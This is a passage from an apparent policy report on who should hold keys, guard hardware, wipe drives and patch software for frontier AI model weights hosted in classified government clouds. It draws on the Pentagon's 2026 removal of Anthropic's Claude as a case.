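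The weakest assumption is that the three parties' shares are independently secure. All three parties might store their shares in the same brand of device, with the same flaw. Decrypting the file also requires combining the shares on one machine, where malicious software could capture the whole key. A foreign state that wants the weights will probably attack all three parties at once and use what it learns from one against the others.

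The table's third column includes a 0.1% chance of a shared flaw, which makes theft under 3-of-3 about 1,000 times more likely than in the simple calculation and leaves 3-of-3 only slightly safer than 2-of-3. Thiergart and colleagues address the same problem in network encryption by requiring at least two encryption devices in a row, from different suppliers. Custodians could similarly buy their key devices from different makers, although NIST warns that a wider mix of technology adds complexity and can lead to mistakes.

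Availability is not independent either, because a party can refuse to cooperate. Under 3-of-3, a developer in a dispute with the Pentagon could withhold its share until its demands were met, which is the kind of veto Hegseth rejected. Under 2-of-3, the host and the agency could carry on without the developer, but they could also make extra copies of the weights without it.

A reasonable compromise would require two parties to agree before an existing copy is loaded onto an approved machine, and all three to agree before a new copy is made or an existing one is moved elsewhere. Splitting a single key cannot enforce this difference, because anyone who recovers the key can use it for either purpose. The parties would also need hardware or software that blocks unapproved copying. Even requiring all three to agree would not stop a thief who takes the decrypted weights from a server's memory.

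### Where weights differ from keys

A modern cipher key is often 256 bits (32 bytes) long, and the weights in the example are about 30 billion times larger. Their size makes them harder to smuggle out, but nobody can keep them in a safe while many chips are using them.

Keys are also easier to replace than model weights. Military units change keys on a schedule, and can do so early in an emergency, so someone who steals last month's key usually can't read this month's messages. Nobody can reset stolen weights, which stay useful until better models overtake them.

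Defenders of joint custody can answer that replacing a stolen key does not undo all the damage either. An enemy who recorded old messages may still be able to read them with that key, so COMSEC also depends heavily on preventing theft. If weights are even harder to replace, that is a reason to guard them more strictly. This answer is convincing for two-person rules but less so for incident reports. A quick report of a stolen key limits the damage because the unit can stop using it. A report of stolen weights mainly protects the remaining copies, because it prompts the parties to change their encryption keys and look for the same weakness at other sites.

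A more serious difference is that weights are harder to protect while in use. Keys are in constant use too, but the Navy can load them into equipment that does not let anyone extract them, and it does not require two-person integrity for such equipment. The equivalent for weights would be the accelerators in the SL5 draft, which would hide the weights from the server around them. Until those chips are available, the servers running the model will be the weak point of joint custody, because two people can watch a technician at a rack but cannot watch everything that software does in a server's memory.

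Staffing would be expensive if custodians had to be present all the time. Covering one post around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or 4.2 people working 40 hours each. Keeping a custodian from each of the three parties on every shift would take at least 13 people per site, before allowing for holidays and illness. They would all need clearances, and most would have little to do.

The parties could avoid most of this burden by calling in custodians only for new copies, transfers, deletions and changes to the decryption key. Approved servers could reload the model automatically after a power failure. The Navy relaxes its rules for encrypted keys and treats those stored on its key-management computers as unclassified. The parties could likewise apply lighter rules to encrypted drives and concentrate on the decryption key and the machines that hold readable weights.

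Emergencies would still cause disagreements. NIST warns organisations to consider the risks of dual authorisation where public safety depends on an immediate response, and a defence agency may also need to respond immediately. The Navy lets a commanding officer order any COMSEC container opened in an emergency, with at least two people present. The official who opened it must then report to the person in charge of the container, who counts the contents and changes the combinations.

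Joint custody could include a similar exception that lets the host and the agency make an emergency copy without the developer's approval. They would have to tell the developer promptly, add the copy to the register and delete it when the emergency ended. The agency would then not have to wait for a company's permission during an operation. But the developer would have to trust the other two to report the copy, unless its own cleared staff could check the register against the servers.

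## Who holds the encryption keys

A register of copies does little good if anyone who obtains a copy can read it. Encryption prevents that, but it also lets whoever controls the keys block the model from starting, whether to stop a thief or to put pressure on a customer.

### How the keys fit together

Most systems encrypt the weights with a *data key*, typically 256 bits long, and encrypt that key with a *wrapping key*. Google Cloud calls this envelope encryption. The wrapping key stays inside a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that stores keys and uses them without revealing them. To load the model, a server sends the encrypted data key to the HSM. If the request meets the conditions in a release policy, such as an approved machine or a second person's consent, the HSM decrypts the data key and returns it, and the server uses it to decrypt the weights.

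With the extra step, the HSM handles 32 bytes instead of a terabyte, and the parties can replace the wrapping key without encrypting the whole file again. Some systems have more layers. In Google's air-gapped cloud, according to Google Cloud's *Encryption at rest*, each stored object has its own key, a second key wraps the keys for a group of objects, and a root key backed by an HSM wraps the second key. In either case, whoever controls the last key and its release policy decides who can decrypt the file.

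### Four possible key holders

| Key holder | What the holder can do | What the other parties rely on |
|---|---|---|
| The host's own service | Manage keys on the account holder's behalf | The host's design, staff and HSMs |
| A customer with its own key at the host | Set the policy, audit the key's use, disable or delete it | The host, which still runs the HSM |
| A customer with a key store outside the host | All of the above, and cut the host off | The outside store staying online and never losing the key |
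| The developer | Choose which software and machines may decrypt the weights | The developer continuing to allow the model to start |

The host's own key service is the easiest to run. AWS's *Key stores* describes a design in which nobody, including AWS employees, can retrieve a readable key, or use a key without the customer's permission. AWS adds that keeping keys in the customer's own hardware costs more and is no more secure. AWS's *Implementation* describes customer-managed keys, which the customer controls from creation to deletion. Google Cloud's *Cloud Key Management Service encryption* describes a similar range of options, from keys in Google's HSMs to keys in an external key manager.

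In these documents, the "customer" is whoever holds the cloud account, which could be the agency or the developer. On Bedrock it may be neither, because AWS keeps the models in accounts that developers cannot access, and AWS presumably controls the keys as well.

AWS's *External key stores* warns that the risks of holding keys outside AWS will exceed the security benefits for most customers. The customer becomes responsible for keeping the key safe and available, and if it loses the key, nobody can recover the data. AWS also recommends a network round trip of 35 milliseconds or less. Delay matters less for model weights, because a model server could need its keys only when it starts, whereas a busy database may need them constantly. But if the key store were offline when the servers restarted after a power cut, they could not decrypt the weights.

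With an external key store, AWS encrypts the data with its own key and the outside key manager then encrypts it again, so neither party can decrypt it alone. A host and one other organisation could use this for simple joint custody of the weights, without splitting a key into shares.

### What government clouds offer

Agencies with unclassified work have most of these options. AWS publishes connection requirements for external key stores in GovCloud, its region for sensitive US government work. AWS supports these stores wherever it offers its key service, except in two regions in China, but its public guidance is unclear on whether that includes the Secret Region. An external store for a Secret system would also need an approved connection to the classified network, so a developer could not keep one in its ordinary offices.

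Google's air-gapped cloud, which offers Gemini, is authorised for Secret and Top Secret work. The customer's administrators can monitor, audit and delete the keys that protect their stored data. But Google defines that data as whatever customers create or supply, which excludes Gemini's weights, so an agency can't assume that its own keys protect them. DISA's rule on "DOD data" does not clearly cover the weights either.

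AWS offers slightly fewer choices in its European Sovereign Cloud. It does not offer key stores backed by a customer's own HSM cluster there, so a government using that cloud that wants its keys in its own hardware would probably need an external key store.

### Why a key holder cannot stop every theft

A server has to decrypt the weights to run the model, and they stay readable in memory while the model runs. A key holder can keep the model from starting by withholding the key. Once the holder releases the key, control of the key alone doesn't prevent someone from copying the weights from memory.

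The operating system, the hypervisor (which lets several virtual machines share one server) and the cloud provider's administrative tools can all access the memory that holds the weights, as elsiejang1 explains in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*. *CloakLM* adds that PyTorch and vLLM, two widely used programs for running models, store the weights in large unbroken blocks and read them in a predictable order. This makes the model fast but the weights easier to find. Another accelerator on the same high-speed link may be able to read them without running any code on the server.

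A technician who copies the encrypted weights from a storage server can't use them without the key. But one who administers the server running the model could copy the decrypted weights from its memory, no matter which of the three parties supplied the key.

### Confidential computing and attested key release

Confidential computing narrows this gap by hiding a running program from the people who operate the machine. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes one version, in which an Intel processor encrypts a virtual machine's memory with keys that the host's software never has. Nvidia's accelerators start in a confidential mode, and the system encrypts traffic between the processor and the accelerators and among the accelerators.

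The developer also needs to know that a distant server really has these protections switched on. Attestation, the signed evidence of what a machine is running, provides this. Nvidia has a reference design for developers whose models run on customers' premises, last updated in June 2026. Nvidia's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* sets out roughly these steps:

1. The developer builds and signs a virtual machine image, encrypts the weights, and writes a policy listing the conditions for releasing the key.
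2. The developer loads the key and the policy into a key manager at the customer's site.
3. The host configures the servers and starts the virtual machine.
4. A verifier sends the virtual machine a fresh random number. The virtual machine replies with signed measurements, which are short fingerprints of its hardware settings, firmware and software. The reply includes the random number, so nobody can reuse an old one.
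5. The verifier compares the measurements with approved values and rejects any mismatch.
6. The key manager confirms who is asking and what the verifier found, then sends the key over a secure channel.
7. The virtual machine decrypts the weights inside protected memory and starts answering questions.

Under this design, the technician who administers the server should no longer be able to read the weights. In Nvidia's *Trust & Threat Model*, the host is trusted to keep the service running but not trusted with the weights or keys. The developer does not see the agency's questions or answers, according to Nvidia's *Introduction* to the design. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper*, written with the security firm Irregular, similarly divides the roles among a model owner, a data owner and a service provider.

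Dell and SpaceXAI already use the technology to protect proprietary weights on Blackwell chips at customers' sites, according to Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions*.

It matters a great deal who administers the key manager. On an air-gapped network, the key manager has to be on the isolated side, probably in a building that the host or the agency controls. The developer writes the key-release policy, but an administrator at the site might be able to change it, and Nvidia's threat model excludes a compromised key-release administrator. If the parties can require two-person approval in only one place, key-manager administration is a good candidate, with the two people coming from different organisations.

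The design also gives the developer some power over maintenance. Nvidia's *Operations and Failure Handling* allows the host to restart or replace the virtual machine in an emergency, but not to obtain the keys. If the repair changes any measured component, the key manager will not release the key until someone reviews and approves the new measurement. This stops a thief from passing off altered software as a repair. But if only the developer can give that approval, an urgent firmware fix could leave an agency without its model.

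### Attestation without an internet connection

On an ordinary network, the verifier gets its reference values from Nvidia. These are signed records of the measurements that genuine, approved components should produce. The verifier also checks with Nvidia whether the company has revoked a chip's identity certificate, which Nvidia's *API Documentation* describes as a real-time check. Running the verifier on site does not by itself remove the connection. The version in Nvidia's *Attestation using Local Verifier* still uses Nvidia's cloud for both. Intel also relies on Nvidia for this data when it checks accelerators locally.

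An air-gapped site has to keep its own copies of the reference values and certificate information. Nvidia's *Reference Implementations* instructs such sites to store the reference values in advance. Nvidia's *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes Trust Outpost, an on-premises service that also stores certificate information and is available to customers that sign an agreement with Nvidia. With this data stored locally, the site can issue the random number, check the signatures and release the key without contacting anyone outside.

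Someone still has to bring in fresh certificate records. If the records are three months old, the verifier may accept a chip whose certificate Nvidia revoked last month. If they have expired, the verifier should refuse to approve the machine, according to Nvidia's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests*, and the model won't start. A missed delivery could therefore accidentally disable a military system.

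An agency that took the keys away from its cloud host would still depend on Nvidia, and on Intel or AMD, for evidence that its machines were sound. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes cloud companies' confidential computing products as essentially collaborations with hardware vendors.

Google sells a connected version of Gemini that runs on customers' premises but needs a continuous link to Google. If the link fails for more than 30 minutes, the protected virtual machines shut down until it returns, according to Google Cloud, so an air-gapped agency could not use this version. Cirrascale, a smaller cloud company, offers a disconnected Gemini server. Its chief executive, Dave Driggers, said in VentureBeat's *Google's Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* (2026) that the model exists only in memory that loses its contents when the power goes off. A defence agency would want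 to know how quickly it could get the model back after a power cut. For customers who can never connect the server, Cirrascale provides a new model by replacing the whole machine.

### What current chips leave exposed

Blackwell's isolation depends on the server's main processor, as Thiergart and colleagues noted. Intel says the processor's protected environment establishes trust in the accelerator and manages the data passing between them. A serious flaw in an Intel or AMD processor could therefore expose the weights even if Nvidia's chip worked as designed.

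Nvidia also excludes physical attacks and side channels (indirect clues such as timing or power consumption). In 2025, several research teams showed that attackers with physical access to a server could defeat the memory protections of commercial processors. VentureBeat's article claims that physical possession of Cirrascale's server would not give anyone access to the model, which is more than Nvidia promises for the underlying technology.

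In a Secret data centre, this gap is less serious than it sounds because the host's guards and locked racks already limit who can reach the machines. Anyone who administers the servers over the network might be able to copy the weights if the host doesn't use confidential computing. If the host uses it, a thief would probably have to get to the hardware or find a flaw in the software. That leaves far fewer people to watch, though they include the host's own technicians.

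The software may well have flaws. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a security analysis of Nvidia's system, calls it a major step forward but finds that some information about the messages between processor and accelerator is not encrypted. Nvidia's proprietary components also make the system hard for outsiders to examine. Thiergart and colleagues describe a different problem, which they call a composition attack, in which someone combines individually authorised operations to send the weights out. Attestation would not catch this, because every program involved is on the approved list.

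The one-terabyte model is also too large for Nvidia's example of a validated server, which has eight Blackwell cards with about 816 gigabytes (760 gibibytes) of memory in total. The parties would need larger accelerators, which Nvidia also supports, or a second server with a protected link to the first. On the older Hopper chips, one mode leaves the links between accelerators unencrypted, according to Nvidia's release notes, so the parties have to check the exact configuration as well as whether the contract says "confidential computing".

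### Hardware designed to hold weights

Experts consulted for *AI Security Priorities* ranked confidential computing fourth in importance among AI security measures and a "tamper-proof secure weight module" eighth. The module would be specialised hardware for protecting weights against theft or misuse. It still has to be designed and built, so a host cannot order one.

*Tessera* (2026) proposes hardware that keeps the weights encrypted in main memory and decrypts them only on their way into the accelerator. The manufacturer fuses a private key into each chip. The developer encrypts the model with a separate key and delivers that key in a form tied to the chip and the approved application. Someone who copied the main memory would get only encrypted weights. *Tessera* is for small edge devices, in which the accelerator shares memory with the main processor, so it doesn't directly solve the problem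 for a data centre. The design would be more relevant if developers let armed forces put models in vehicles, which OpenAI's Pentagon agreement does not allow.

For larger systems, Thiergart and colleagues point to Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design in which the accelerator controls its own memory and need not trust the main processor. They also suggest running only combined programs that someone has verified cannot leak the weights. This would avoid waiting for a chip maker but complicate the developer's software. *CloakLM* breaks up the weights and shuffles their layout in memory so that a raw copy is much harder to use. It is meant to supplement confidential computing, because scrambling the weights protects them less than keeping them out of an attacker's reach.

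### A developer key that expires every 30 days

The developer of the trillion-parameter model could hold the wrapping key and let it expire every 30 days. Each month, an employee with a security clearance would bring a renewal to the Secret site. If none arrived, the key manager would stop releasing the data key. The technology for this largely exists. AWS lets customers import a key with a short expiry date, and recommends this as an alternative to an external store. In Nvidia's design, a model will not start if its developer has disabled its key. An air-gapped version would also need a clock that the site's staff cannot turn back.

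An expiring key does little against theft. A thief who takes only an encrypted drive cannot read it anyway, because the wrapping key is in the HSM, and one who has copied readable weights from memory no longer needs a key. Expiry matters when someone loses control of a working installation, including its key manager. For example, an enemy might capture a site, or an agency might forget about a backup system after a contract ends. If an installation were lost 12 days after the last renewal, it could be restarted for at most 18 more days, unless the enemy broke into the hardware first.

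This protection makes the system less reliable for the agency. If 1% of monthly deliveries fail, independently of each other, the chance of at least one lapse in a year is 1 − 0.99¹², or about 11%. A key that lasts 60 days but is renewed every 30 lapses only after two missed deliveries in a row, which cuts the chance to about 0.1%. However, a longer-lasting key also keeps a lost installation usable for longer.

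| Arrangement | How long a lost installation stays usable | Chance of an accidental lapse in a year | Agency's warning if the developer stops renewing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous link, 30-minute limit | Up to 30 minutes | Depends on the connection | Up to 30 minutes |
| 30-day key, renewed every 30 days | Up to 30 days | About 11% | Up to 30 days |
| 60-day key, renewed every 30 days | 30 to 60 days | About 0.1% | 30 to 60 days |
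| No expiry | Indefinitely | None | Not applicable |

These figures assume that an expired key stops the model immediately. If expiry only blocks new starts, a running model continues until its server restarts. A late courier then doesn't interrupt the agency's use of the model, but a captured machine keeps working until someone turns it off.

Disputes are a bigger problem than late couriers, because a key that lasts longer only delays the cutoff a dispute could cause. If Claude had depended on a 30-day key and Anthropic had stopped renewing it when it refused the Pentagon's terms on 26 February 2026, the last key would have expired by 28 March. In September the Pentagon still had about a tenth of its classified work left to move off Claude. Anthropic might well have kept renewing the key, but the department would have depended on its goodwill. Emil Michael had wrongly said that Anthropic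 could shut down a deployed model, and an expiring key would have given the company that power.

Those who want the host to be the main custodian would keep the wrapping key in the host's HSM, with no outside expiry date. They could point out that customers will blame the host when the model fails to start, even if the developer caused the failure. Their case weakens if confidential computing works well, because the host can then operate the servers without being able to read the weights.

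Supporters of developer control would want to keep the expiry date because it is one of the few safeguards that work on a network the developer cannot see. They could offer a longer period before expiry, or promise in the contract to renew the key during any dispute, although a court might be too slow to enforce the promise. Nvidia's *Appendix D. Lifecycle and Change Control* requires documented authority, an audit record and a recovery procedure before anyone stops key release in an emergency. For a military system, the parties would also have to agree that a commercial disagreement does not count as an emergency.

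Under full government control, the agency would own the HSM and hold the only wrapping key, which would not expire. It could still use confidential computing to prevent the host's staff from accessing the weights and the agency's data. But the developer would have no technical way to prevent extra copies, and could reasonably ask for something in return, such as a record of every key release.

If joint custody let any two of the three parties renew the key, through a threshold arrangement, the developer could not switch off the model alone. A forgotten installation would still expire unless two organisations chose to keep it running. The host and the agency could cooperate to use the model after the licence ended, but they would have to do so deliberately, and the key manager would have a record of it. For a guarded data centre, this seems better than a key that only the developer can renew,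 since expiry adds little protection there against an ordinary thief.

### A test with dummy weights

A demonstration could settle some of the factual disagreement. The parties could build the system on an isolated network and load it with a terabyte of random numbers in place of real weights, so that a leak would do no harm. One team of attackers would get full administrative control of the servers, and another would get physical access for a fixed period, say eight hours. The organisers would then cut off the developer and Nvidia for 90 days while the host's staff restarted the servers, replaced a broken accelerator and installed an urgent firmware fix.

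Nvidia's acceptance tests cover part of this. They check that the key manager refuses altered software, that the model does not start once its developer has disabled the key, and that administrative tools cannot bypass the protections. They do not include a physical attack or a long period of isolation. To pass, the system must also "fail closed", meaning that the model stays off if the key manager breaks down. This is the right result for protecting weights but may be wrong for a defence agency.

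If the administrators failed to get the weights and the model restarted successfully throughout the 90 days, the host could no longer argue that it needs the keys to provide a reliable service, and the agency would have much less reason to fear a developer's key-release policy. If the second team got the weights within its eight hours, the guards at the site would matter more than who holds the keys, and a developer would do better to bargain for the right to inspect the building.

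## Who guards, wipes and destroys the hardware

Someone has to guard the machines and eventually dispose of them, regardless of who holds the keys. In the trillion-parameter example, the one-terabyte file passes through at least seven places in a commercial Secret cloud, and most of them keep their data when the power goes off.

| Where the weights are | Do they survive a loss of power? | Who handles the hardware |
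|---|---|---|
| Delivery drive | Yes | A courier, then the host |
| Storage servers | Yes | The host's technicians |
| Server memory | No | The host's technicians |
| Accelerator memory | No | The host's technicians |
| Local caches and crash records | Yes, if they are on a drive | The host's technicians, who may not know they exist |
| Backups | Yes | The host, perhaps at a second site |
| Failed parts | Drives yes, ordinary memory no | The host, then whoever repairs or destroys them |

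On government premises, the agency's staff or its contractors do the host's part.

Servers and accelerators use dynamic memory, or DRAM, which loses its contents without power. Switching off the machines therefore removes the readable copies of the weights and leaves the encrypted ones on the drives. However, when a server fails, its software may save the contents of memory to a drive for engineers to study, and this crash record could contain readable weights. The host can turn this feature off but might overlook it.

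The delivery drive is easy to forget, because it still holds a complete model after the host has copied the file. In a policy it has since reissued, the NSA (2019) limited each magnetic or solid-state device to a single data transfer, partly because its methods of wiping such devices destroy them. A developer that delivers weights to a classified site should expect never to see the drive again, and can ask for proof of its destruction. (The o3 weights reached Los Alamos before Venado joined a classified network, so OpenAI may have been able to take its drives home.)

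### What a secure room adds

Intelligence Community Directive (ICD) 705 sets the US standard for rooms that hold compartmented intelligence. Thiergart and colleagues summarise its main requirements. The walls, floor and ceiling must form a continuous barrier, with no gaps around ducts or cables. Sensors must cover every entrance and detect movement inside. Guards must respond to an alarm within 15 minutes if the material is in locked containers, or within five if it is out in the open.

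A running server can't be locked in a safe, so the five-minute limit is the relevant one. Five minutes is long enough to pull a drive out of a rack. The SL5 draft would require a vestibule with interlocking doors at every entrance and exit, which would make it harder to leave with a drive. Employees from the most highly vetted group would have to escort outside repair staff at all times and log everything the visitors did.

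ICD 705 covers compartmented intelligence, and the example model runs on a Secret network, so the defence agency's cloud would not need such a room by default. The host might have one anyway if it also serves intelligence agencies. A developer that wants this protection for its weights has to ask for it in the contract.

### NIST's rules and the NSA's

The general US guide to wiping storage is *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* by Chandramouli and Hibbard (2025), known as SP 800-88. NIST published its second revision in September 2025. *Sanitization* means making data unrecoverable, and in the public draft of that July, Chandramouli and Hibbard defined three levels of it:

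- *Clear* overwrites everything a user can reach through the device's normal interface. It stops simple attempts at recovery.
- *Purge* defeats the best laboratory techniques but may leave the device fit for reuse.
- *Destroy* also defeats the best laboratory techniques, and the device can never store data again.

Clearing works badly on solid-state drives, which keep spare capacity that users cannot reach. In the draft's example, a drive has 1,024 gigabytes of physical storage, but the user can address only 900. The other 124 gigabytes could still hold about an eighth of the example model's weights after someone overwrites everything visible. Repeating the overwrite, once a common practice, adds very little protection, and Chandramouli and Hibbard advise against it.

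NIST's guide does not apply to national security systems unless the officials responsible for them approve it. The NSA's *Storage Device Sanitization Manual*, reissued on 19 February 2026, sets stricter rules for classified media. It includes no method of purging a drive for reuse. Staff must grind up a solid-state drive in an approved machine or burn it at more than 500°C. They may demagnetise an ordinary hard disk if they then bend its platters, but they must burn the recent disks that use heat to record data.

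Ordinary memory (DRAM) is the exception, because the NSA counts it as sanitized after an hour without power if staff have also removed any backup batteries. The rule excludes several newer kinds of memory that keep their contents when the power is off.

The manual applies to the NSA and the contractors that use it. Other contractors follow the rules of whichever government body oversees their security, so a developer should ask which rules its host follows instead of assuming the strictest ones apply.

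In the manual, the NSA wants staff to destroy devices in bulk where feasible and mix the debris. This works against the developer, because a failed drive may wait in a storeroom until there are enough others, and monitoring software won't detect if it goes missing. A register of copies should therefore track each drive until staff destroy it.

### Destroying the key instead of the drive

A host that has encrypted the weights can erase them by destroying the key, a technique called *cryptographic erase*. Overwriting a terabyte at 500 megabytes per second takes about 33 minutes, while destroying a key usually takes a fraction of a second. It also erases every copy that depends on that key, including copies on drives that nobody can reach. Chandramouli and Hibbard note that cryptographic erase may be the only practical way to purge cloud storage, because the customer has no access to the physical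 drives.

Erasing the weights by destroying their encryption key works only under strict conditions. The host must have encrypted the weights before first writing them to the drive, since an earlier readable version could survive in the drive's spare capacity. Every copy of the key must be destroyed, including backups and any copy a third party holds for safekeeping, because one surviving copy makes all the encrypted copies of the weights readable again. If the host destroys only the wrapping key, no readable copy of the data key can remain. No readable copy of the weights can exist anywhere else, such as in a crash record.

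Splitting the key changes who can carry out the erasure. If any *k* of *n* shares can recover the key, destroying *n* − *k* + 1 of them makes recovery impossible. In a 2-of-3 arrangement, two parties have to destroy their shares. In a 3-of-3 arrangement, one is enough, so the developer could make every encrypted copy unreadable without entering the building. The Pentagon would see that as a kill switch. The developer also could not be sure that the erasure had worked, because somebody may have kept a copy of the key after a server reassembled it.

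NIST says the final version of SP 800-88 also clarifies when cryptographic erase may be acceptable with keys managed outside the storage device. This matters if the developer or the agency holds the key. The NSA's manual does not list key destruction among its methods, so on a classified system a host should treat key destruction as an extra step and still destroy the drives.

### Broken parts that cannot go back

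In an ordinary data centre, the host returns a failed drive or accelerator to its maker, which replaces it and may study the fault. Chandramouli and Hibbard count a part exchanged under warranty as outside the owner's control. They count a part being repaired as still under control if the repairer has signed a contract protecting the data, or if the repair takes place on site under supervision.

A failed drive from the Secret cloud normally has to stay on site. If it is too damaged to run its own erase command, physical destruction is the only option. Because the maker doesn't get the drive back, the host may have to pay for the replacement unless it has negotiated a warranty that accepts proof of destruction instead.

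An hour without power should remove the weights from an accelerator's main memory, which is DRAM. But accelerators are a harder case because the circuit board usually has other chips that keep data without power, such as the ones that store firmware. Weights should not be stored in those chips, but somebody has to confirm that they cannot be. The NSA suggests asking the manufacturer for a *statement of volatility*, which lists the kinds of memory in a product. Chandramouli and Hibbard warn that manufacturers describe volatility in different ways, which makes the statements hard to compare.

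The agency's security officer may decide that the permanent chips must be destroyed whatever the statement contains. A technician could remove them and return the rest of the board, but the maker might then be unable to test it. In many cases the host will probably destroy the whole accelerator. If the example system has 64 accelerators and 5% fail each year, the host would destroy about three a year. The host would also have to diagnose faults itself or bring the maker's engineers into the room under escort. Cirrascale's practice of replacing the whole Gemini server to supply a new model would be expensive if the old server could never leave.

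Guarding, wiping and destroying the hardware is clearly the duty of the host and the agency. The developer cannot destroy the drives because it may not enter the room that holds them, and it cannot know when a part has failed unless the host or agency tells it. But it can reasonably insist that they make no exceptions to the wiping and destruction rules for hardware that has held its weights, for example when a host short of accelerators wants to send a few back for repair.

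### When the agency drops the model

Suppose the defence agency cancels its contract and changes to another developer's model. Removing the old one takes work from several parties.

| What has to go | Who removes it | Evidence the developer could receive |
|---|---|---|
| Weights in server and accelerator memory | The host, by cutting the power for an hour | Maintenance record |
| Stored copies, caches and crash records | The host | Certificate for each destroyed drive, or a record of key destruction |
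| Backups | The host, at every site | The same |
| Keys and copies of keys | Every party that holds one, including the developer | Log from the key manager |
| Versions the agency fine-tuned | The host, on the agency's instructions | Written confirmation from the agency |
| Delivery drives | Whoever kept them | Certificate for each drive |

The developer and the agency could disagree over what happens to the fine-tuned versions. These contain most of what the developer wants back and perhaps some of the agency's classified information, so neither side can safely let the other keep them. Destroying them is the obvious answer, but the agency would lose whatever it spent on the training.

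The NSA's manual covers devices headed for disposal or recycling, but the host will want to keep using good drives in the same Secret cloud, and some may also hold other customers' data. The keys would probably be destroyed when the contract ends, and the drives physically destroyed years later, when the host retires them. The contract should require that the developer get proof of both.

Chandramouli and Hibbard recommend a certificate for each device. It records the maker, model and serial number, the method and tool, the date, how somebody checked the result, and that person's name, signature and location. A classified site may not want to release the serial numbers or the location. The agency could instead show the certificates to one of the developer's cleared employees, who would compare them with the register of copies and report only whether they matched.

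The host should sign for the drives, since its staff destroy them, and the administrators of each key manager should sign for the keys. The agency should confirm that the list of copies is complete, because only it knows every network on which it used the model. Its authorising official could sign a final statement covering all the copies.

Chandramouli and Hibbard point out that records made only at the point of destruction show that the host sanitized particular devices, but not that it sanitized all of them. Suppose 50 drives held the weights during the contract, and the host had an independent 99% chance of registering each drive when it first received them. The chance that at least one drive went unregistered is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. Software that blocks writing weights to unregistered drives would help more than better destruction records.

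No certificate can prove that nobody copied the weights before the host destroyed the drives. A technician who copied them in the second year of the contract would still have that copy.

### What happened to Claude's weights

The Pentagon's break with Anthropic was the first public case of this kind, and the department extended the removal deadline twice. Hegseth's original six-month deadline would have fallen on 27 August 2026. The removal order of 6 March moved it to 2 September, and a second, nearly identical memo dated 2 April moved it to 29 September, according to Breaking Defense (2026). The department also set up an official website where offices report their compliance.

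CBS News reported that the March order also gave contractors 180 days to stop using Anthropic's products on Pentagon work. Most of them would have used Claude as an online service and never held its weights, so they could comply by cancelling a subscription. A cloud company with a copy of the weights on a classified network had much more to do, and no one could tell from a count of compliant offices whether it had done that work.

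Some systems could also keep the model. Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026) reports that the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, could exempt critical work that had no alternative if the unit submitted a plan to reduce the risks. An expert quoted in the version on LexisNexis thought the exemptions reflected how hard it is for most vendors to certify that they have removed Anthropic completely.

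On 5 October the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude. It stopped later than planned because Claude was part of several systems, according to 정 (2026) in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*. According to hronika.info's *Anthropic в чёрном списке, однако всё ещё на посту* (2026), BBC sources, including former military personnel and contractors, said that Claude had still been in active use the week before. At least some copies of the weights were therefore probably still on the servers at the end of September.

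It is unclear whether the hosts then destroyed the keys or the drives, whether any exempted system still has a copy, and whether Anthropic has received proof of deletion. The lawsuits may also have delayed any deletion. Chandramouli and Hibbard advise organisations to check their record-keeping duties before wiping anything, and lawyers on either side might want a copy of the disputed model preserved as evidence.

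## Who patches the software and replaces the model

The host has to patch the software around a model many times before deleting the model. That software includes firmware, which is built into devices such as accelerators, and inference software, which loads the weights and runs the model. Safety filters are separate programs that screen requests and answers. The agency will also occasionally want newer weights.

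The table gives a likely division of the work for the trillion-parameter example. Because the host sells the model as a finished service, DISA's rules make the host responsible for fixing defects in everything except the model itself. The other entries are inferences based on who has the skill and access.

| What changes | How often | Supplier | Tester | Approver | Installer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
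| Operating system and firmware | About monthly, sooner if urgent | Software and hardware makers | Host | Host | Host |
| Inference software | Up to twice a month | The developer or an open-source project | Host, with the developer | Host | Host |
| Safety filters | When new kinds of misuse appear | Developer | Developer, then agency | Agency | Host or the developer's cleared staff |
| Weights | Perhaps a few times a year | Developer | Host and agency | Agency | Host |

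Fixes to the open-source program vLLM give an estimate of how quickly inference software changes. Version 0.12.0 fixed a flaw that GCVE's *CVE-2026-22773* (2026) recorded in January 2026. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-41523* (2026), version 0.22.0 fixed a more serious flaw, which reached the US government's vulnerability database in June. By the autumn, vuln.today listed a fix in version 0.32.0. That is about 20 numbered versions in under a year, so a Secret site that updated once a quarter would skip five or six at a time.

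### Moving an update onto a Secret network

A *cross-domain transfer* is a controlled movement of data between networks of different classification. People who do this work call the less classified network the low side and the more classified one the high side. Procedures vary between sites, but an update typically goes through these stages:

1. The supplier computes a checksum of the file and signs it with a private key, so that anyone can confirm where the file came from and that nobody has altered it.
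2. The host's staff on the low side check the signature, scan the file for malware and try the update on a test system built like the Secret one.
3. The file crosses through a one-way device called a data diode, which has a transmitter on the low side and only a receiver on the high side. If there is no diode, a cleared employee copies the file to a new drive and carries it in.
4. Staff on the high side check the signature and scan the file again, then install it on an isolated test server.
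5. The host approves a routine change. The agency approves one that affects what the model does or how much risk the system carries.
6. The host updates a few servers, watches them, and then updates the rest.
7. If something breaks, the host goes back to the earlier version, which it has kept for this purpose. This is called a rollback.

Even the full set of weights would cross a one-gigabit diode within hours, and most patches are far smaller, so the delay comes mainly from testing and approving the update. Reporting problems to the supplier is also slow, because an error message from a Secret server may contain classified information and somebody has to review it first.

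Weights don't fit this procedure well because the developer will want to encrypt them in transit, and a scanner cannot inspect an encrypted file. The host can scan the accompanying software and rely on the signature for the weights, but a signature proves only where a file came from, not that it is safe. The vLLM flaw of June 2026 allowed a malicious model to run an attacker's code on the server that loaded it, although only under an optional setting.

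With confidential computing, someone also has to approve the patched component's new measurement. If the developer checks the patch on the low side and signs the expected measurement, the patch and the signed measurement can cross to the high side in the same package.

Rolling back to an old version also restores its flaws, so the key manager should stop accepting that version once the new one has proved stable.

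### A flaw in software for running models

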